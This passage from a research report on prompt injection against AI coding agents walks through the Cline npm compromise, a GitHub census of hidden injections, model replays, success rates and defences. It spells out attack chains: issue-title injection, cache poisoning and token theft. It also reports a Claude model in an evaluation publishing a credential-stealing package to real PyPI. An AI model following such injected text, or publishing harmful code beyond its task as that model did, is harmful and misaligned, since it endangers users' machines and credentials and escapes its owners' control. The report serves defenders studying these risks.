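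| Fake Claude Code plugins | Hundreds of contaminated repositories appeared; the number of victims is unknown | It ran the plugins |
| Amazon Q extension | Users received the tampered version, but AWS says the code did not run | The attacker wanted it to delete files and cloud resources |
| Nx packages | Attackers stole credentials and exposed private repositories | It searched for files worth stealing |
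| Mandiant's case | A worm reached about 100 repositories in one company | It recommended the first poisoned package |

Where attacks did spread, they spread through a package, a plugin or a skill. These already have distribution systems that deliver code to many machines, so the attacker doesn't have to build one. The unauthorised Cline release also spread through a package registry.

An attacker may not need to hijack an existing package. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for language models. Researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, these files named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would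 contact their server when run, and one did so within an hour. This shows that someone else's documentation can direct machines to a name that anyone could have registered, although a single contact doesn't establish whether an agent or a person installed the package.

An agent can also start the spread without an outside attacker. Trent recounts a cybersecurity evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. The model believed it was in a simulation, but its isolation had failed. It created the package with code to steal credentials and published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to more systems.

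## The Cline case, from an issue title to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person published version 2.3.0 of the CLI on npm without Cline's permission. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The person used one of Cline's tokens to publish it, and the most likely explanation of how they got the token starts with the title of a GitHub issue.

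### A triage agent that anyone could start

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

The workflow's formal permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change any code. The only secret Claude could access directly was the key used to pay for Claude.

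Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed that the workflow pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes testing this on a copy of the repository, using his own API key and changing the workflow only to get more detailed logs. In the issue title, he claimed that Claude had to install an extra package, which appeared to come from Cline's own repository, before it could continue. Claude installed the package in every attempt. A package can run a script during installation, so Khan's code ran before Claude could inspect it.

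The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the public competition on indirect injection. Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made, so there is no success rate to compare with the competition's. But his request looked like ordinary setup work, and it reached Claude inside the owner's prompt.

### The cache between two workflows

Code on the triage runner couldn't publish anything. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night.

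The two workflows did share a cache, where GitHub keeps files such as a project's dependencies so that workflows don't have to download them on every run. Any workflow that runs on the project's main line of code can read and write to the cache, even if it wasn't set up to use caching. Rizwan explains that a saved entry can't be altered, but an attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, then save malicious files in their place. The nightly workflow would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

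Willison (2026) attributes the problem to both workflows caching their dependencies under the same name. Khan and Rizwan describe a broader weakness, in which an attacker could write to the cache from the triage workflow even if that workflow never used it. According to Khan, GitHub had made the attack easier in November 2025, when it began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day.

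Cline had protected its full releases better than its nightly ones. The workflow for full releases didn't load the cache, and Cline told Khan that this workflow required a maintainer's approval. Neither precaution stops someone with a stolen token, who can publish from any computer.

The nightly tokens could also publish full releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two catalogues of editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both nightly and full releases. npm can tie a token to a package, but Cline's nightly and full CLI releases shared a package.

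The table follows the chain Khan described and adds the failed token replacement and the release. How the real attacker got from the triage workflow to the token is partly inferred.

| Link | What it needed | What it supplied | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | A GitHub account and a workflow that ran for anyone | The attacker's title in Claude's prompt | The attacker would have needed another way to start the agent |
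| Claude follows the title | A model that mistook the title for a setup step | A request to install a package | Maintainers would have had an odd issue to close |
| The harness installs the package | Permission to use the shell | The attacker's code on the triage runner | Claude might have posted a misleading reply |
| The code replaces cached files | A cache shared with the nightly workflow | Malicious files waiting for that workflow | The attacker could have stolen the key for Claude and tampered with issues |
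| The nightly workflow loads the files | A release process that trusted the cache | The attacker's code beside the publishing credentials | The malicious files would have gone unused |
| The attacker copies the npm token | A nightly token that could publish full releases | The ability to publish the CLI from anywhere | The attacker would have lost access when the nightly run ended |
| Cline deletes the wrong token | A check that didn't cover the exposed token | A stolen token that still worked | The npm attack would have ended on 9 February |
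| The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | A registry that still accepted the token | An unauthorised script on users' machines | The stolen token would have harmed no users |

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. The only response he mentions is a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

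Cline also began rotating its credentials, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. This worked for both extension catalogues, but for npm, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens but didn't include the exposed one.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the warning to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. Cline also said it had audited all releases since 21 December and found none unauthorised. The audit's conclusion was correct, but checking past releases can't detect a stolen token that nobody has used yet. Testing the old token would have shown that it still worked.

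At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later. According to the advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026), Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, so the release was live for about eight hours.

Version 2.3.0 stood out because it came from a user account and had no signed record of its origin. Cline's earlier versions had come through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package directly from an approved GitHub workflow and can attach such a record. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that Cline had enabled trusted publishing but had not disabled ordinary tokens, which npm recommends doing. Trusted publishing gave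 little protection while anyone with a valid token could still publish.

### How the token was probably stolen

Khan demonstrated only the first part of the chain, in which an issue title gets Claude to run an outsider's code. In a later note reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he stresses that he worked on a copy of Cline's repository and did no overt testing on the original. He had used the cache technique in other investigations, and he inferred the rest of the chain from Cline's workflow files.

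Cline has confirmed the vulnerable configuration, the shared cache and the failed rotation. It has also confirmed that the exposed npm token was the one used on 17 February. Rizwan describes the theft only as something an attacker could have done, but he credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in the nightly workflows.

Those signs were failures between 31 January and 3 February that matched a known side effect of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. He concluded that someone had probably poisoned Cline's cache, though he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the triage workflow.

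Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found evidence of an attempt through that workflow. He searched public archives of GitHub activity with Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely resembled Khan's tests. The account that opened the issue, whose name imitated one of GitHub's own, closed it about five minutes later and retitled it as a user error. The account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

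The first hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan published his findings, so his article can't have prompted it. But his test copy was public, and anyone could see his trial issues from 2 January. Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the method there. Keeping the copy private would have been safer, although Aikido Security had already published research on the same kind of misconfiguration.

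Bargury also states with high confidence that this account stole the credentials on the evening of 27 January, US Eastern time, and later published version 2.3.0. He gives the time of the theft as the minute the issue was opened, but under Khan's description of the attack, the attacker would have had to wait about 22 hours for the next nightly run. Bargury cites no record that connects the account to the npm release. A working draft in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), from the day before he published, still lists as an open question whether someone else had obtained and used the token.

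The Hacker News writes that Khan's route is "exactly what happened", but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan's route is still the best explanation, because someone tried the injection on the real repository, the nightly workflow then showed signs of tampering, and a token exposed to that workflow was later misused. But the public evidence doesn't show the token leaving the runner or identify who took it.

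### About 4,000 downloads and a harmless program

The most widely quoted figure, about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, comes from StepSecurity. The headline relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) treats downloads as machines, but one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages too. The download count is plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Microsoft also reported a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the unauthorised script did run on some machines.

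Cline and the official advisory both rate the harm to users as low. Version 2.3.0 contained the same Cline program as the previous release, and the only functional change was the script that installed OpenClaw. Cline reports that nobody accessed or stole user data.

Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, agrees that the impact was low and compares the attack to a prank. He thinks users didn't need to replace their credentials, because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Likhith warns that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a machine and its secrets, but that danger depends on the service running. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script installed the latest version.

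The low rating fits what the attacker did with the token, but nothing in Cline's systems prevented the attacker from using it to do more harm. SafeDep points out that the same kind of script could have delivered a program to steal credentials, or given the attacker remote control, on every machine that installed the release.

The potential harm was much greater before 9 February because the nightly workflow also held working tokens for the extension catalogues. Cline had recently announced five million installations, and editors can update extensions automatically. The anonymous email suggests that someone may have obtained the OpenVSX token, although Cline found no unauthorised extension releases. Bargury's working draft rates the vulnerability as high and its actual impact as low.

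### What Cline changed

Most of the failures had nothing to do with AI.

| Failure | Did it involve AI? | Cline's response | Link it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text could direct an agent with a shell | Yes | It removed the triage workflows; any future ones will be read-only and have no shell | From an issue to code on the runner |
| The nightly workflow trusted the shared cache | No | It removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials | From the triage workflow to the release workflow |
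| npm accepted a long-lived token | No | It now publishes to npm only through GitHub workflows and keeps no long-lived npm tokens | From a stolen npm token to a release |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | No | It replaced all publishing credentials and now tests whether revocation has worked | From a stolen token to one that survives rotation |
| Nobody acted on Khan's report | No | It began setting up a formal reporting process with deadlines | None directly, but attackers should have less time |
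| Nightly tokens could publish full releases | No | It began reviewing its automation credentials | None yet |

Khan had recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity with its own credentials, but Rizwan doesn't list that among the changes. A separate identity matters less for npm now that Cline has no long-lived token there, but it would still limit what a thief could do with a nightly token for an extension catalogue.

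Trusted publishing stops a thief from reusing an npm token days later on another computer, but malicious code inside an approved release workflow might still publish a package while the workflow runs. Cline therefore also needed to stop loading cached files in that workflow.

AI still made the attack much easier to start. Khan notes that outsiders previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or exploit a flaw in the pipeline. Rizwan writes that letting a model with shell access read untrusted text in CI is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But an ordinary scripting mistake can have the same effect. The day before the malicious Cline issue was opened, the same account attacked a New Relic test repository through a branch name, without using an AI agent.

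Some evidence suggests that Cline now handles reports better. In May 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a separate critical flaw in Cline's project-management tool, which Cline fixed in version 0.1.66. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes an Oasis employee saying that Cline's team responded "very quickly".

The same combination of weaknesses has since appeared elsewhere. In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a chain that began with an injection into the workflow that labels Codex issues and used cache poisoning to work towards OpenAI's npm package.

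## How often attacks occur and how often they succeed

One issue title was probably enough to start the Cline attack, but a single case doesn't show how often attackers try this or how often they succeed. To find out how often they try, Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Public competitions and developers' own tests measure how often attempts succeed, but their conditions differ a good deal from those of a real attack.

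### A search through 142.7 million items

Most of the material, 95.1 million items, is every public issue and pull request opened on GitHub from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million or so are issues, pull requests and comments from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025.

In a trial, Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, and others came from people quoting such phrases while reporting vulnerabilities or testing injection filters. The researchers therefore switched to searching for text hidden in HTML comments.

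| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, after removing routine markers left by software | 4,902,477 |
| A small model suspects an instruction to an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text doesn't come entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| A person confirms the finding | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the two models had accepted. Many projects give contributors a template with hidden guidance, and GitHub copies it into each new issue or pull request. Without the check, the contributor would appear to have written that guidance.

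The stronger model was poor at recognising attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 candidates as attacks, and the human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a milder category. Nobody reviewed the text the models had rejected, so the search may have missed more attacks.

The final count was 43 attacks, about 2% of the confirmed findings and one in every 3.3 million items. Most of the hidden text was harmless. Projects had written 1,519 of the findings to coordinate their own agents, for example by letting one agent claim an issue and keep others off it. Another 374 steered what an AI wrote, such as the language of its reviews. A further 345 either restricted agents, asked them to identify themselves, or set traps to expose them.

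Hidden text for AI is becoming more common, mainly because more projects use it to coordinate their agents. The rate rose from 7.0 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Attacks did not increase over the same period. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and the June count includes the eleven copies of one account's bait issue.

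Nakibly and Babo also searched README files, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read. Four of the two million most popular repositories contained an attack, but there were only two distinct instructions, each found in an original repository and a renamed copy. A separate search of 250,000 newly created repositories found none.

### What the attackers wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to hijack the agent for an unrelated task, and eight to dictate the agent's verdict. In one of Microsoft's projects, for example, an attacker hid a note written as a message to the agent that screens new issues. In it, the attacker told the agent to let the issue through, claiming that someone had already reviewed it. If a project relies on such an agent to keep hostile text away from more powerful agents, a successful attack of this kind would let the text reach them.

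Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these targeted a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues, five targeted an agent in a CI workflow, and two targeted a code review agent. The other 19 attacks targeted any agent that read the text.

Some of the attackers were probably researchers or bounty hunters. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers commonly use to confirm that an exploit ran. The attackers' accounts were also well established, and those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief. They excluded 11 declared tests that could do no harm.

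Few projects remove the attack text afterwards. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared. The attacker had removed seven of those, all bait issues, and only one attacked project had deleted the item itself. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that looks through old issues for duplicates could still read it.

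### Replaying the attacks on five models

The search found attempted attacks but doesn't show whether any agent obeyed them. To estimate how well the attacks might work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models offline. Each model played the kind of agent the attack addressed, with a short prompt and four simulated tools, including a shell. They recorded the tool calls the model requested in a single response and ran none of them. They then repeated every trial with the HTML comments removed.

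| Model | Obeyed (of 43) | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

Eight attacks (19%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, though one succeeded only in part. Four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict worked, as did four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, but none of the hijackings did. Eleven of the hijackings used the same bait, and counting them as one attack would raise the rate to about 24%. Seven of the eight successes were against a triage agent. Nakibly and Babo point out that projects naturally choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue.

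Luna had also done the first screening in the search for hidden text. An injection that caused Luna to classify it as harmless would therefore be missing from the 43, although the researchers had written the screening prompt to guard against this.

The other four models never followed the hidden instructions, but some of them also failed to complete the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in about half the trials and never mentioned the injection, so a maintainer would have seen a missing result with no explanation. It also returned no answer in six trials without the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible part of the issue.

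Zero failures in 43 single responses also doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that obeyed such text 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 43 independent trials. The replay used simplified prompts and scored longer attacks on their first step alone, so a real workflow could be easier or harder to attack.

No model obeyed an attack after the researchers removed the HTML comments. This was almost certain in advance, because the search had selected attacks written in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result supports filtering out HTML comments but is not evidence about visible instructions.

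### Attacks that the census cannot see

The census excludes visible text, so it leaves out the title that started the Cline attack and would also leave out the pull request and issue titles that Guan used in Comment and Control. Attackers who know that GitHub strips hidden comments for its own cloud agent have a good reason to use visible text instead, but nobody has counted how many do.

The census also excludes private repositories. Its search of public GitHub could not find an attack by a contributor to a closed project, as in the Azure DevOps case. It also does not cover instruction files, source code, web pages, error reports or tool descriptions.

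Even on public GitHub, Nakibly and Babo could have missed most attacks in comments. They found none, but their complete collection from June to September covered only new issues and pull requests. The comments came from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held roughly 2% as many issues as the complete collection.

One in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum rate for injection attempts on GitHub. It is also an average over a great many projects, many of which may have no agent worth attacking. Google's gemini-cli received four of the 43 attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the latest of the four was number 28,901. Up to that point, at least one in about 7,200 of the project's issues and pull requests contained a hidden attack, more than 400 times the overall rate.

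### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* measured how well people can mislead a model when they try hard. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Several of the companies whose models were tested also sponsored it, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

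Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 agents that used other tools, and eight agents that operated a computer through its screen. In a typical coding scenario, the agent worked in a copy of a real open-source project, and the attacker controlled a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The attacker might have to get the agent to add a backdoor while it fixed a bug. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it out of its final message to the user.

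Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 4.82% for other tools. The paper suggests that the coding scenarios, which came from real sessions, were more like the models' safety training. But the tasks and attacks differed between settings, so the lower rate isn't good evidence that coding agents are inherently safer.

None of the models was most vulnerable in coding. For two of them, the published rates also give an upper limit on the attack success rate in coding. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.6% of tool attempts and 1.1% of computer-use attempts. Both rates are above its overall rate of 0.5%, so its coding rate must have been below about 0.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 8.9% and 16.2%, against 8.5% overall, so its coding rate must have been below 8.5%. All these models are now about a year old.

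The paper calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack, because participants could see the whole conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and attacked models without the filters that some vendors add. That bound is reasonable for an average attacker but not for a skilled one, because the rates count every attempt, including clumsy first tries that participants never submitted for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submitted attacks.

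Although the success rate per attempt was very low, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Gray Swan later replayed 44 of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. An injection developed against a strong model may therefore also work on many weaker ones.

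### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The companies run or commission the tests and decide which results to publish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that attacks on Astra have a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan ran the test using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The result combines coding with computer use and other tools. OpenAI also reports that resistance to indirect injection in its own automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also used that test's automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra, so the model may score lower against unfamiliar attacks.

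Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's attack success rates as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The same passage gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts as 20.0%, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%. The two companies evidently ran different tests, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable.

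VentureBeat reports older results from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
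| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's card | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's card | Not given here | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's card | Not given here | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's card | Not given here | 8.5% within 15 |

The perfect coding score applies only to the attacks Anthropic tried in that environment. Khan's issue title, worded as ordinary setup work, succeeded every time against the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5.

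A success rate means little without a description of the attacks used, as results for Opus 4.5 show. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts against the model succeeded. The rate was 2.5% when Gray Swan replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model. It was 4.7% on another Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as "very strong".

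### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 of them fail is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore be a poor defence against someone who can open issues for free.

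Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates the danger. On the benchmark where single attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Opus 5 also did slightly better than predicted. At 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

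The likely reason is that success rates vary widely between targets. Suppose one scenario in ten gives the attacker a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine give none. The average is still 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable scenario but in none of the others, so the overall success rate is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance per attempt. Most owners are therefore at less risk than the average suggests, but an owner in the vulnerable tenth is at greater risk and has no easy way of finding out.

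Attackers can also learn from their attempts. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. For several models, successes came faster partway through, possibly because someone had found a method and reused it. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Once an attacker has succeeded, the original success rate per attempt is no longer a useful estimate of their chances.

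An attacker can also try 100 wordings on a private copy of a well-known project, with the same workflow and the same model, and avoid the attention that opening 100 strange issues on the real project would attract. The limit of 15 attempts in the two recent system cards is useful for comparing models, but it is a low estimate of how many attempts a patient attacker can make.

### High test rates, rare attacks and real incidents

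Researchers have reported success rates of 84% with poisoned rule files and 85% with false error reports, and most of the attacks in the GitInject tests worked on live workflows. These tests measure how often a working agent obeys hostile text once it has been given that text. The census, which found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items, measures how much of all the text on public GitHub is hostile, so its low count is consistent with the high success rates.

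The number of successful attacks depends on both rates. If all 43 hidden attacks had reached an agent as easy to mislead as GPT-5.6 Luna, about eight would have succeeded over more than a year. Against the other four models, there might have been no successes. We would therefore expect few known victims from this channel, even if agents are very easy to mislead under the right conditions.

Attackers have to work to arrange those conditions. The poisoned rule files and the false error reports both presented the attacker's command as a normal step in fixing a problem. Several of the hidden notes on GitHub are instead written as urgent system overrides, a style that newer models have probably encountered many times. If attackers switch to requests that look like routine work, the replay results will be a poor predictor of how often they succeed.

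Attackers may also have had little reason to target AI agents so far. Most of hackerbot-claw's attacks exploited ordinary scripting mistakes, which give the same result every time and don't depend on a model's judgement.

Rare attacks can still lead to serious incidents, because a single success can do a lot of harm. Whoever stole Cline's token needed only one successful attack to put a script on users' machines. Attackers also concentrate on the most valuable targets, as the figures for gemini-cli show, so the average over all of GitHub understates the risk to those projects.

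### Which cases become public

Most of what is known about these attacks comes from people who had a reason to publish. Researchers who try to hijack an agent and fail usually have nothing to present at a conference, so published demonstrations greatly overstate how often attempts succeed. StepSecurity reported that Claude Code had refused hackerbot-claw's instructions, but it did so while describing a campaign that had succeeded against other projects.

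Published cases also come disproportionately from well-known products. A flaw in Claude Code or Copilot affects more people, gets more attention and may qualify for a bounty. These products have many CVEs partly because many people are looking for flaws in them. A little-known agent may have no CVEs because no one has examined it. When Marzouk tested a wide range of AI code editors, his general methods worked on every one.

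The census avoids part of this bias because it covered every new public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, regardless of who owned the project. The attacks it found were still concentrated on a few large technology companies, so attackers seem to prefer prominent targets. Bounty hunters may explain some of this preference. But 12 of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed had fewer than ten stars.

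There is also a bias toward undercounting, because thieves don't publish their attacks and victims may never notice them. Using a stolen key leaves nothing in the project, and an attacker can delete the issue that started the attack. The Cline attack became public because someone used the stolen token to release a package that anyone could inspect. If the thief had only read data with the token, or sold it, the attack might never have been counted.

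## Which defences break which link

An owner who doesn't know how often attackers succeed can still work out which link of an exploit chain each defence acts on.

| Defence | Link it acts on | What an attacker can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse injected instructions | The model follows the attacker's text | Reword the text until the model accepts it | Some refused or unfinished work |
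| Filters on incoming text | The text reaches the model | Write text that resembles ordinary project material | False alarms and lost content |
| Approval gates | The harness runs the tool call | Ask for something that looks routine | Interruptions, or the price of a second model |
| Sandboxes and network limits | The action reaches files or servers outside | Misuse whatever the limits allow | Setup work, and tasks that need the network |
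| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The agent holds something worth stealing | Use the credential within its scope and lifetime | More credentials to manage |
| Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions | The attacker's text influences a consequential tool call | Corrupt the data or the agent's answer | Tasks that require acting on outsiders' text |

Training, approval gates and most filters rely on a model or a person judging text or actions correctly, so an attacker can defeat them with better wording. Sandboxes, credentials and separation enforce fixed limits regardless of the wording, although an owner can still set those limits too loosely.

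### Training the model and writing it rules

AI companies train models on examples of injections so that the models learn to ignore them. This works well against known attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, obeyed only 2% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo test suite. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised that rate to 96% with a program that repeatedly revised its attacks based on the results. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 jailbreak and prompt injection defences they tested. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

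These results assume a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. They date from 2025, and the models behind the defences, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker than current ones. Still, they show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt.

Owners who can't retrain a model can give it written rules instead. Spotlighting, the marking technique Microsoft uses in its Azure DevOps server, held the success rate of the fixed AgentDojo attacks to as low as 1%, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

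In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote much more specific rules. They turned records of known attacks and agent failures into a security policy that stays in the system prompt for the whole session. They tested it on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding requests.

| Defence | Harmful actions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One SkillShield policy for all types of attack | 43.6% |
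| Llama Guard 3, a separate filtering model | 42.7% |
| A SkillShield policy for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| A SkillShield policy for the exact type of attack | 14.5% |

All the policies had the same maximum length, so one that covered more types of attack had less room for each. The 14.5% applies only if the owner knows which type of attack to expect, and few owners of a general coding agent do. The general policy did better at stopping models from writing malware, cutting the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

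SkillShield caused few unnecessary refusals, with models declining an average of 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents completed the tasks. That matters because under the policy Fu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of legitimate requests for sensitive operations.

The results also provide little evidence about indirect injection, because the harmful request in the experiments was the task itself. Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions planted in project files, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the policy. When they disguised the requests with standard jailbreaks, SkillShield still outperformed other defences at preventing malware, but no longer did so at preventing harmful actions.

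### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines text before the model acts on it, then removes it, blocks it or adds a warning. Some filters follow a fixed rule, such as stripping hidden comments. Others use a trained classifier to recognise injections by their wording.

Nasr and colleagues tested four such classifiers. Their automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attack used each classifier's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider attacking a real product would often lack. But people in a red-teaming competition with over 500 participants also got past the classifiers, with 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

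Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. They presented the attacker's request as a company rule or a required step, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks, which probably include most of the hidden notes that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub.

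### A review of 18 defences

In a January 2026 review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot conclude that most of the 18 defences they cover stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. This is not a useful summary, because the figures behind it are not comparable with each other.

The review contains no new experiments. It gives the number of defences as 18 in its abstract but 12 in its list of contributions. Its main table of adaptive attacks credits the results to Nasr and colleagues but differs from their paper. The table gives PIGuard's bypass rate as 89%, where the paper has 71%, and Model Armor's as 78%, where the paper has more than 90%. Two of the six defences in the table, TaskTracker and Instruction Detection, aren't among the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested.

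Even the original figures can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on tasks like those its developers had used, and they warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable. The review also cites much better results for some defences, such as a fall in attack success from 41.2% to 2.2% with Progent, a system for limiting an agent's tools. Those results come from other studies that used other attacks, so Progent's 2.2% can't be compared directly with PIGuard's 71%.

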